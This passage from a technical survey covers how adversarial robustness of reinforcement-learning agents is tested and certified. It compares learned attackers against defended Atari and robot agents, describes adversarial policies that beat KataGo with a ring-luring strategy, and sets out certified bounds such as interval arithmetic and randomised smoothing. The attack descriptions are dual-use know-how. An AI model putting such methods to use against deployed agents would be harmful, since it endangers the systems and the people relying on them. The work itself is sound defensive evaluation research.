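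A poorly trained learned attacker may be little more effective than noise. Sun and colleagues trained two learned attackers, SA-RL and PA-AD, for the same number of steps. On Pong, with a budget of 0.0002, SA-RL lowered a DQN agent's score only from 21 to 20, while PA-AD lowered it to −21. On Road Runner, with a budget of 0.0005, the agent scored 46,278 without an attack, 43,615 under SA-RL and zero under PA-AD. The ranking of the simpler attacks reversed between the two games. On Pong, the agent scored −10 under Huang and colleagues' attack and 14 under Pattanaik and colleagues', but on Road Runner it scored 17,012 under Huang's and 5,765 under Pattanaik's.

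The attacker's training settings, such as its learning rates, matter as much as the method. Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL and PA-AD attackers on Walker2d with 216 combinations of settings. Only one SA-RL attacker reduced the agent's return to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to the return without an attack. About a tenth of the PA-AD attackers reduced it to between 500 and 1,000. A researcher who tried 30 of the combinations at random would have a 97% chance of finding one of these strong PA-AD attackers, but only a 14% chance of finding the strongest SA-RL attacker, and so would probably have called an undefended agent robust after testing it with SA-RL alone.

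### Defended agents under a stronger attack

Weak tests are a particular problem for defended agents, because a defence may work only against the attacks its designers tried. Sun and colleagues re-tested agents that Oikarinen and colleagues had trained with RADIAL, a method that minimises an upper bound on the training loss under any allowed perturbation. On Road Runner, with a budget of 3/255, the mean returns were:

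| Attack | RADIAL with DQN | RADIAL with A3C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39,102 | 30,854 |
| Random noise | 23,766 | 30,690 |
| Preferred action less likely | 9,808 | 30,198 |
| The same with momentum | 35,598 | 29,936 |
| Action with the lowest *Q* | 39,866 | 29,988 |
| Largest change in action probabilities | 18,994 | 31,170 |
| PA-AD | 1,366 | 29,768 |

Oikarinen and colleagues had reported over 10,000 points for the DQN agent under attack. Sun and colleagues measured between 9,808 and 39,866 points with the older attacks but only 1,366 with PA-AD. Two of the older attacks did less harm than random noise, so a test using only those two would have been almost worthless.

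The ranking of the two agents also changes. The DQN agent scores higher without an attack, and it still scores 38,214 under PA-AD at a budget of 1/255. At 3/255, the A3C agent scores over 20 times as much as the DQN agent. RADIAL therefore did not fail in general. A stronger attack also does not always expose a weakness. On another game, Bank Heist, PA-AD reduced the DQN agent's return to 397, while the best older attack reduced it to 460, a small difference given how much returns varied between episodes.

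Earlier results on robot tasks also looked worse under PA-AD. On Walker2d, Zhang and colleagues reported a return of 3,239 ± 894 in 2021. Sun and colleagues list the same figure as the return under Robust SARSA, and report 1,224 under PA-AD. On Ant, an agent trained with the regularisation from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper scored 2,511 under SA-RL and −1,296 under PA-AD.

An agent may also resist the attack it trained against better than it resists other attacks. Sun and colleagues trained their agents by alternately improving the agent and a PA-AD attacker. On Hopper, the resulting agent scored 2,521 under PA-AD but 1,529 under SA-RL. Testing with PA-AD alone would have overstated its robustness by about 1,000 points.

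Sun and colleagues rank agents by average return across five attacks, one of which is random noise. On Walker2d, the 2020 agent has a higher average return than the 2021 agent (3,259 against 3,178) but a worse lowest return (1,042 against 1,224). An attacker who can choose the attack will not use random noise, so the lowest return is the better measure of robustness.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

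A defence may make harmful observations rarer, or it may only make them harder to find with a gradient. A test with PGD cannot distinguish between these effects, so researchers need adaptive attacks designed or tuned to overcome the particular defence.

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, for example, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each correct label. These classifiers do not act over many steps, but an attacker searches for harmful inputs in the same way as against an agent. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy under the PGD attack was 56%, compared with 5% for a classifier trained in the usual way.

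PGD failed because it needs successive gradients to point in roughly the same direction. On the ordinary classifier, the cosine similarity between successive gradients was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. On the classifier trained by reinforcement learning, it was about −0.2, so consecutive steps partly cancelled out. That classifier's gradients were also much smaller.

Most of the advantage disappeared under AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks. Under one of its gradient attacks, the two classifiers were 17% and 15% accurate. The drop from 56% to 17% may overstate the difference between the attacks, because the two tests probably used different budgets. The ordinary classifier did better under AutoAttack than under PGD.

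Another test by Zou and colleagues is more conclusive. The classifier trained by reinforcement learning correctly labelled 49% of the altered images when they were computed on that classifier, but only 8% when they were computed on the ordinary one. PGD had therefore failed to find harmful images that existed when it was run on the classifier trained by reinforcement learning.

An attacker without access to the target normally does less damage than one with access, as Huang and colleagues found with Atari agents. If an attack transferred from another network does more damage than a direct one, the direct attack is not working properly and its score should not count as evidence of robustness. This check requires only a second network trained without the defence.

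Reinforcement learning did seem to help when Zou and colleagues combined it with training on attacked images. The resulting classifier reached 36% under the same AutoAttack component, compared with 25% for ordinary training on attacked images, and also resisted transferred images better. Disrupted gradients are therefore a reason to test a defence further, but they do not prove it is useless.

The same check would be useful for the agents that Qu and colleagues trained. Their method limits how strongly the loss reacts to changes in the observation, according to the 2025 survey by Wu and colleagues. This may make the policy more stable, but it may also make the attacker's search harder.

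A programming error can also make a search fail. An attack that pushes the action as far as possible from its usual value starts at the true observation, where the difference and its gradient are both zero, so it needs a little random noise to start. Andam and colleagues report that the original code for one defence scaled this noise incorrectly when searching for perturbations during training, and that later projects copied the mistake. A similar error in a test would make any agent look robust.

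### 2,328 attackers for each agent

Andam and colleagues compared six defences on three robot tasks. To find strong attackers, they tested each agent against 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 Robust SARSA attackers. Earlier researchers typically used 30 to 200 attackers and often did not report which settings they had tried.

One reason for the large number is that the best settings differ between defences. For each of the six defences, Andam and colleagues took the 5% of PA-AD settings that lowered the return most, or about 22 out of 432. They measured how far two such sets *A* and *B* overlap with the Jaccard similarity:

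$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If two sets of 22 settings have five in common, the similarity is 5/39, or 13%. Andam and colleagues found low similarities and concluded that researchers must tune the attacker separately for each defence.

The conclusion is sensible, but the overlap alone is weak evidence for it. If 100 settings work almost equally well against two agents, chance will determine which 22 rank highest for each, and the two sets will differ even though every setting transfers well. A more direct test would be to attack each agent with the settings that worked best against another and report how much higher the agent's return is than under its own strongest attacker.

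The other reason is that the mean and median can hide rare collapses. As described earlier, the agent that ranked first by both measures across 432 PA-AD settings collapsed under some of them. This happens easily when most attackers are ineffective. For example, an agent that earns 5,000 against 420 settings and nothing against the other 12 has a mean of 4,861 and a median of 5,000. An agent that earns 4,500 against all 432 scores lower on both measures, even though a capable attacker would use one of the 12 settings that leave the first agent with nothing.

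RADIAL is one of the six defences. Among the others, SA-Reg penalises the agent during training if a small perturbation could change its action probabilities. SA-ATLA alternates between training the agent and training an SA-RL attacker, and PA-ATLA does the same with a PA-AD attacker. WocaR-RL trains an extra network to estimate the agent's worst-case return. Andam and colleagues' Advis estimates this return from ordinary training episodes, which it reweights as if an attacker had made good actions less likely and bad ones more likely.

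The table gives each agent's return without an attack, followed by its return under the strongest attacker:

| Defence | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
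| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, WocaR-RL has the highest return without an attack and the lowest under attack. Advis has the highest return under attack on all three tasks, but its lead on HalfCheetah is only 83 points. RADIAL keeps 99% of its clean return on HalfCheetah and Advis keeps 86%, so RADIAL would rank first on that task if the score were the share of clean return kept under attack.

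Robust SARSA, the oldest and simplest of the three attacks, was the strongest against 10 of the 18 agents in the table. SA-RL was strongest against seven and PA-AD against one. Sun and colleagues found PA-AD strongest in most of their tests, but they used different agents and a less extensive search. An attack's strength in one set of tests therefore doesn't reliably predict its strength in another.

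Leaving out a single attack can reverse a ranking. On Walker2d, PA-ATLA's agent earned a return of 4,701 under the SA-RL attack and 3,736 under PA-AD. Ranked by the lower of those two scores, it would have placed above Advis, whose lower score was 2,155. But Robust SARSA reduced PA-ATLA's return to 1,624, which put Advis ahead.

The comparison between Advis and SA-Reg on Walker2d also depends on how many attackers the average includes. Andam and colleagues computed CVaR, here the average return under the strongest attackers, for cutoffs from the top 1% to the top 10%. Advis is better up to about 2%, and SA-Reg is better above that. If the calculation covers all 2,328 attackers, 2% is about 47 of them.

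This 2% does not measure how likely a dangerous attacker is in the real world, because the fraction depends on which settings the researchers included. If they added another 2,328 attackers that never worked, the same 47 would make up 1% of the total. CVaR across attackers helps show whether a low score comes from one lucky attacker or many, but the minimum is more relevant to an opponent who can search as thoroughly as the researchers did.

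For the six defences, the test took about 8,292 CPU-hours per task, or three and a half days on a computer with 100 processor cores. Each attacker took about 36 minutes. These figures don't include training and tuning the agents. A smaller search may come close to the same results. When Andam and colleagues picked Robust SARSA settings at random, they got closer to the full search's best results as they tried more settings, up to 56, but found no stronger attacker.

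Andam and colleagues developed, tuned and tested Advis themselves. The scores of all six defences may be too high because of how the team selected the training settings, as described earlier. The team also tested each defence on its own, without the regularisation that earlier papers had added to some of them, so the poor results for SA-ATLA, for instance, may not apply to the combined version that Sun and colleagues tested.

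Advis's lead was small in some of the additional tests. On Hopper with a budget of 0.1, it earned 1,116 under Robust SARSA, compared with 1,079 for SA-Reg. With A3C instead of PPO, their minimum returns on Hopper were 996 and 992. Advis still looks promising, especially on Walker2d, but an independent comparison would be more convincing.

### Opponents that learn to win

In a two-player game, an attacker can instead train an opponent whose behaviour makes the victim fail. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Adversarial Policies* with simulated humanoid robots. In one game, the victim must run past an opponent to reach a finish line. A normal opponent won 47% of the time.

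Gleave and colleagues kept the victim's policy fixed and trained a new opponent against it, using less than 3% as many training steps as the victim had. This opponent won 86% of the time without standing up. It lay on the ground in odd positions, and the victim fell over. The victim did much better against this opponent when the researchers hid the opponent's position, so seeing those odd positions had caused the falls.

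Wang, Gleave and colleagues later applied the method to KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Their attacker won over 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, yet it plays Go poorly enough that amateurs can beat it. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't recognise the danger until it is too late. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, used the same strategy to win 14 of 15 games against a top program without help from a computer.

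KataGo's record against other strong players did not reveal this weakness. A playing-strength rating averages results against the opponents a program has faced, and none of KataGo's had been trained specifically to beat it. The attacker's win rate also depends on how many moves KataGo may examine before it plays. More search made the attack less successful but did not stop it, so reports of the win rate should include the amount of search.

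In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences: training KataGo on positions from the known attack, repeating the cycle of attack and retraining several times, and using a different type of neural network. Some of the defended programs could withstand the old attacks, but new attackers trained against each defended program won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games respectively. Most found new versions of the ring attack.

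The old attacker's low win rate showed only that the program had learned to handle that attacker. To measure a defence, researchers have to train a new attacker after the defence is in place.

### Natural changes

Robustness to an attacker does not guarantee robustness to ordinary changes in the image. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, applied blur, rotation, compression and changes in brightness and contrast to Atari images. Agents trained to resist attacks often coped worse with these changes than agents trained in the usual way.

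These agents had learned to resist changes of at most ε to each pixel, often one grey level. Brightening the whole picture by ten grey levels changes every pixel by ten times that amount, and a slight rotation can turn a black pixel at the edge of an object white. The training gave no assurance that the agents would cope with such images. It may even have led them to rely on features that survive tiny changes but not larger ones, though this is speculative.

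Korkmaz's finding does not invalidate scores under attack, but it limits what they mean. A robot at risk from a hacker needs a different test from one that will only ever face bad weather. Schott and colleagues cover both cases with one definition, in which robustness is the expected return over the changes an agent will meet after training:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi(\phi \mid \pi)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\phi}\,[\,G\,]$$

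Here φ is a change to the task or the observations, and Φ gives the probability of each change. Natural changes, such as rain, do not depend on the agent's policy π, so Φ is the same for every agent. But an attacker can study π first and pick the change that harms it most.

If researchers know roughly how often each natural change occurs, they can sample changes at random and calculate a confidence interval for the failure rate, which they cannot do for attackers. The weak point of a natural test is the choice of Φ, because an agent tested on fog and rain may still fail in snow.

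### No common standard

In their 2025 survey, Wu and colleagues conclude that the field still has no unified standard for measuring robustness under attack. Most studies use their own tasks and a few particular attacks, which makes it hard to compare defences fairly. Wu and colleagues also criticise the field for focusing on performance and paying too little attention to safety constraints, how much computation a defence needs and whether it can run in real time.

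RoAd-RL fixes the tasks, budgets and number of runs, but none of its three attacks uses a learned adversary. The software library that Andam and colleagues released with Advis includes Robust SARSA, SA-RL and PA-AD. It also saves the random seeds and the return of every episode, so other researchers can recalculate the results with a different summary statistic. Andam and colleagues have so far concentrated on robot tasks with continuous actions.

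A fixed list of attackers would make results easier to reproduce, but developers could tune their defences to it, and the Go experiments show that an agent that beats old attackers can still lose to new ones. A better standard could require every paper to train new attackers against the finished agent, using a set number of attack methods, settings and training steps, and to publish the lowest return found. Each agent would then face a similar effort to break it, although the procedure might still suit some defences better than others.

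## Guaranteed lower limits on actions and return

A certified bound covers every change to the observation within the budget ε, including changes that no attack has found. Researchers derive it by calculating the range of outputs the network could produce under those changes, so, unlike a test result, it does not depend on how well anyone searches for harmful observations.

### Passing a range through the network

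The simplest method is interval arithmetic. Each input value becomes a range, from ε below the observed value to ε above it. A network layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the products. The lowest possible sum uses the low end of each range where the weight is positive and the high end where it is negative, and the highest possible sum uses the opposite ends. Many networks then replace negative sums with zero, which is easy to apply to both limits. Repeating this for every layer gives a lower and an upper limit for each output.

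*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) shows, for example, that a small network's output lies between −5 and 9 when its two inputs are between 0 and 1. This proves that the output never exceeds 10, but leaves open whether it always stays below 5.

For a DQN agent, the outputs are the estimated returns of the actions. If *Q̲* and *Q̄* are the lower and upper limits, the attacker may be able to force any action in this set:

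$$\Gamma(s) = \{\,a : \overline{Q}(s,a) \ge \max_b \underline{Q}(s,b)\,\}$$

Suppose the limits on the actions' scores are 3 to 5 for moving up, 2 to 4 for staying and 0 to 1 for moving down. Staying could score 4 while moving up scores 3, so an attacker might force the agent to stay. Moving down can never be chosen, because it scores at most 1 and moving up scores at least 3. If Γ contains only one action, that action is certified.

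Γ can also include actions that no attacker could force, because interval arithmetic bounds each value separately, even when the values depend on each other. For example, suppose a network has one input *x* between 0.4 and 0.6. Its middle layer computes *x* and 1 − *x*, and the score for "left" is their sum, which is always 1. The score for "right" is always 0.85, so the agent always goes left. But each middle value ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, so interval arithmetic puts the score for "left" between 0.8 and 1.2 and cannot rule out "right".

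Splitting the input range solves this. For *x* between 0.4 and 0.5, the other middle value is between 0.5 and 0.6, so "left" scores at least 0.9. The other half of the range gives the same result, which certifies the action. But the computation needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving every input range once creates 256 cases for LunarLander's eight inputs and 2²⁸²²⁴ for a typical Atari agent. CROWN, which Andam and colleagues list alongside interval arithmetic as a well-known method, gives tighter limits by tracking some of the links between values, but it needs more computation.

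### From certified actions to a worst-case return

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, the paper that introduced RADIAL, compare three measures built on these limits. The first, the action certification rate (ACR), comes from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper. It is the share of steps at which the agent's action is certified:

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|\Gamma(s_t)| = 1\,\big]$$

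If the ACR is 90%, no attack within the budget can achieve an action-change rate above 10% at those same states.

The absolute worst-case reward (AWC) is a lower limit on the return. It is the lowest total the agent could collect if the attacker could force any action in Γ at every step:

$$\text{AWC}(s) = \min_{a\in\Gamma(s)}\big[R(s,a) + \text{AWC}(s')\big]$$

Here *s*′ is the next state, and AWC is zero once the episode has ended. To compute the AWC, the program finds Γ at the starting state, tries each action in it and repeats this at every state it reaches. It follows one sequence of actions to the end of the episode, then goes back to the last untried action and continues from there. The AWC is the lowest total reward over all sequences. If the game and the policy are deterministic, the search includes every sequence that an attacker could force, so the worst-case return cannot be lower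 than the AWC.

The amount of computation depends on how many steps have more than one possible action. Two possible actions at each of ten steps give 1,024 sequences, but two at each of 80 steps give about 10²⁴, far too many to try.

The greedy worst-case reward (GWC) avoids this by following a single sequence of actions. At each state, it uses the action in Γ with the lowest estimated return or, for A3C, the lowest probability, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The method assumes that the action that looks worst now also leads to the worst episode. In the earlier example with two rooms, the GWC would be 50, the return from the right room, although the attacker could reduce the return to 10 in the left room.

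GWC is never below AWC, because the full search includes GWC's sequence. But GWC only estimates the true worst-case return and doesn't guarantee a lower limit. It can be above or below that return, since its sequence may also include actions that no attacker could force.

To check this estimate, Oikarinen and colleagues used the first 80 steps of Freeway, a game in which a chicken earns a point each time it crosses a busy road. They did 20 runs at each budget and recorded whether the agent earned its first point within those steps. GWC and AWC agreed in every run at budgets of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, presumably in grey levels. At 1.3 and 1.4 they agreed in 37 of 40 runs, and in the other three GWC was too high. ACR matched AWC less closely.

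This is encouraging, but the test was easy. Each run has a yes-or-no outcome, so the two measures can differ only when the full search finds a way to stop the agent and the greedy sequence does not. A greedy choice also has many more chances to go wrong in a full game.

### Why certified actions are not enough

An agent with 99% of its actions certified over a 200-step episode still has two steps at which an attacker might change its action. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that even one early change may lead to a completely different episode. The ACR covers only the states on the undisturbed path, and after a change the agent may reach states where none of its actions are certified. In the invented grid example, agent A could have 19 of its 20 clean steps certified and still end up in the pit.

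Their Atari results include some striking mismatches. The figures below are means over 20 runs, with a budget of 1/255 for PGD, GWC and ACR. SA-DQN is a DQN agent trained with the regularisation from Zhang et al. (2020).

| Game and agent | Clean return | Return under PGD | GWC | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, undefended A3C | 21 | 21 | −21 | 0% |
| Pong, RADIAL with A3C | 21 | 21 | 21 | 75.5% |
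| Freeway, SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| Freeway, RADIAL with DQN | 33.2 | 33.35 | 33.25 | 99.8% |
| Road Runner, SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 | 60.2% |
| Road Runner, RADIAL with DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 | 99.4% |

On Road Runner, SA-DQN has 60% of its actions certified but a GWC of zero. On Pong, the RADIAL agent has a quarter of its actions uncertified and still gets the maximum GWC, probably because many moves in Pong do not matter. GWC is not a proven lower limit, and RADIAL's GWC on Road Runner is higher than its clean return, though the difference is within the margin of error.

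An agent that ignores its observations can also have an ACR of 100%. A DQN agent trained on Freeway with an alternative version of the RADIAL loss had this ACR. It scored exactly 21.75 both without an attack and under PGD at three budgets, and its GWC was also 21.75. Like the PPO agent on the motorway, it may have been taking the same action whatever it observed. It scored lower than an undefended DQN agent, which scores 33.9 without an attack.

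### Guarantees from random noise

Interval bounds get looser as the input ranges grow. Randomised smoothing does not need these bounds because it treats the network as a black box. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of each new observation, during and after training. If the noise is much larger than the attack, noisy observations with and without the attack look nearly the same on average, so the agent's results cannot differ much. The guarantee applies only to the agent with the added noise.

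The attacker has one budget *B* for the Euclidean length of all its changes over the episode:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \le B$$

Here δₜ is the change at step *t*. The attacker can save its budget for the moments that matter most and adapt to what the agent has done so far. This makes the proof harder than for image classifiers, because the agent's actions may reveal something about the noise it received. Kumar and colleagues proved that the worst case is no worse than if the attacker had spent the entire budget on a single value of the first observation. If the agent achieves some result, such as winning, with probability *p* without an attack, then under any such attack:

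$$P(\text{win}) \ge \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big)$$

Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula gives these guaranteed chances of winning:

| Chance of winning without an attack | *B* = σ | *B* = 2σ | *B* = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 61% | 24% | 4% |
| 99% | 91% | 63% | 25% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 86% | 54% |

The exact value of *p* is unknown, so Kumar and colleagues estimate it from 10,000 episodes and give the bound with 95% confidence. Even if an agent won all 10,000, they could conclude only that *p* is at least 99.97%, which limits the guarantee at *B* = 3σ to 67%.

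To certify a mean return, the method applies the formula to the chance of exceeding each possible return and adds up the results. The version of CartPole used lasts at most 200 steps, and the mean return is the sum of the chances of surviving to each step. An agent that survived every step of all 10,000 episodes would have a guaranteed mean of about 197 points at *B* = σ, 175 at 2σ and 112 at 3σ.

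The tests covered CartPole, Mountain Car, 250 steps of Freeway and a version of Pong that ends after one point. On CartPole and one-point Pong, the smoothed agent's guaranteed mean return was higher than the return of an undefended agent under an actual attack. But on a full game of Pong, the guarantee was useless. The formula has to cover games in which one small change ruins everything that follows, while in Pong each point barely depends on earlier ones. An attacker also needs a larger total budget to do damage throughout a longer game, but the agent cannot tolerate more noise just because the game is longer.

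These budgets are also much smaller than they may appear. A change of one grey level in every pixel of an 84 × 84 image has a Euclidean length of 84 grey levels. One point in Pong takes about 100 steps, so an attacker who makes this change at every step needs a total budget of 84 × √100 = 840 grey levels. Guaranteeing a 91% chance of winning under this attack, for an agent that normally wins 99% of the time, would require a σ of 840 grey levels, over three times the difference between black and white. Noise that strong would hide the ball, so the guarantee cannot realistically cover the one-grey-level PGD attack described earlier.

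### CROP and later smoothing methods

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) limits the attacker's perturbation at each step to a Euclidean length of ε, so the total perturbation can grow over the episode. It certifies both actions and returns.

For actions, they average the agent's *Q* values over many noisy copies of the observation. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the two highest averages, rescaled so that the lowest possible *Q* value is 0 and the highest is 1, the action cannot change as long as the attack is shorter than this radius:

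$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\big)$$

More noise increases the first factor but tends to bring the two averages closer. For most agents on Pong, suitable values of σ were between 0.01 and 0.03. With σ = 0.03, *q*₁ = 0.8 and *q*₂ = 0.6, the radius is 0.0088. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this radius would cover a change of about two grey levels in one pixel. The averages are estimated from random samples, so this certificate also holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

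For returns, the simplest CROP bound limits how far the mean can fall. With *H* steps and a range of possible returns from *G*min to *G*max, the largest possible loss is:

$$(G_{\max}-G_{\min})\,\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{H}}{\sigma}$$

If ε is a tenth of σ, the drop in mean return that the bound allows exceeds the whole range of returns after 157 steps, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. Wu and colleagues therefore prefer a bound on a percentile, such as the median. With the same ratio of ε to σ and 200 steps, the median return under attack is at least the 7.9th percentile of the noisy agent's unattacked returns. With 1,000 steps, it is at least the 0.08th percentile, which is usually close to the worst episode in a large test.

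Mu, Marcolino and colleagues object in *ReCePS* (2023) that CROP's guarantees cover only attackers who do not adapt during the episode. Kumar and colleagues' theorem seems to remove this restriction for the percentile bound, because an attacker limited to ε at each of *H* steps can use at most ε√*H* in total.

The third CROP bound comes from a tree search for deterministic games, much like AWC. The search uses the radii to list the possible actions at each state and follows every resulting path. It starts with a budget of ε = 0 and increases it step by step, adding a branch whenever another action becomes possible. This gives a lower limit for each budget. On Pong, the limits were useful only for small σ and very small attacks.

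Mu and colleagues calculate a lower limit on the mean return by solving an optimisation problem over how far an attack can shift the distribution of episodes. Their method also covers attackers who change some of the agent's actions directly. They report tighter limits than those of Kumar and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues show that their own formula for a single probability cannot be improved without knowing more about the game, so any improvement for the same attacker probably comes from how each method estimates the mean from a limited number of episodes.

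### The share of all inputs that are unsafe

Corsi and colleagues ask how much of the input space is dangerous instead of checking only the states an agent visits. The tester defines a range of inputs and a rule for the output, for example that a robot must not turn towards a nearby obstacle. The Adversarial Rate is then:

$$\text{Adversarial Rate} = \frac{\text{volume of inputs that break the rule}}{\text{volume of all inputs in the range}} \cdot 100\%$$

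Their tool, ProVe, computes it with interval arithmetic and repeated splitting. It splits each region until the limits prove that the region is safe or unsafe, or until the region reaches a minimum size. Even deciding whether a single unsafe input exists can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, so the method suits small networks.

Corsi and colleagues trained thousands of agents on a grid task and a robot navigation task. They found that unsafe inputs can be concentrated in small regions that ordinary tests are unlikely to reach but that still have a major effect on safety. Suppose an agent has eight inputs and is unsafe only in a region that covers a tenth of each input's range. That region is 0.1⁸, or 0.000001%, of the input space, so a test of a million random inputs would have about a 1% chance of hitting it.

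The same example shows why a low Adversarial Rate does not necessarily mean the robot is safe. If the robot has to pass through that tiny region to reach its goal, it will be in danger in every episode, while a much larger unsafe region may be harmless if the robot never goes there. Corsi and colleagues therefore also collect the unsafe inputs that ProVe finds and measure how often they lead to collisions.

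### A bracket around the worst case

A certified lower limit and a test together bracket the worst-case return:

$$G_{\text{certified}} \;\le\; G_{\text{worst}} \;\le\; \min_{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\nu_k}[\,G\,]$$

This works only if both figures are for the same agent, task and type of budget. If a bound uses smoothing, researchers also have to attack the smoothed agent.

For SA-DQN on Freeway, the lower and upper limits on return under attack are both 30.0. Its ACR is 100%, so no attack within one grey level could have changed any of its actions in the tested episodes, and PGD did not reduce its return. However, the ACR may have been rounded up, so a few steps could be uncertified. Wu and colleagues also report no gap between their tree-search bound and the return under PGD over a wide range of budgets.

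At the other extreme, the undefended A3C agent on Pong scored 21 under PGD, but its GWC is −21, so its AWC must be −21 as well. Its worst-case return could therefore be anywhere from a total defeat to a perfect win. On Road Runner, SA-DQN's bracket runs from 0 to 44,300. A wide bracket can mean that the bound is loose, the attack is weak, or both. Kumar and colleagues found that their smoothed agents did much better under attack than the guaranteed minimum, but could not tell which of these explanations was true.

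Even when the limits on each agent's worst-case return are far apart, they can show which of two agents has the better worst case, provided the lower limit for one is above the upper limit for the other. This holds in Kumar and colleagues' result on one-point Pong, where, with 95% confidence, the smoothed agent's worst case is better than the undefended agent's under any attack within that budget.

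Robot tasks usually have no guaranteed lower limit. ACR, AWC and GWC are designed for a small set of discrete actions and do not apply directly to continuous ones. Even the large search by Andam and colleagues improves only the upper limit. Smoothing could in principle provide a lower limit, since Kumar and colleagues used it to certify an agent with continuous actions on Mountain Car. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) addresses risk-sensitive objectives rather than the mean.

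Certifiable robustness may also reduce performance. SA-DQN's return of 30.0 on Freeway is 3.9 points below the clean return of the undefended DQN agent. If an attack is unlikely, this certain loss of performance may matter more than the guarantee.

Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the term "certified defence" for training methods like theirs, because these methods cannot guarantee anything about unchecked observations. A certificate also does not cover larger budgets or changes outside the certified set, such as rotated images and altered physics. RADIAL's DQN agent on Road Runner had nearly all of its actions certified at a budget of one grey level, but its return collapsed under PA-AD at three.
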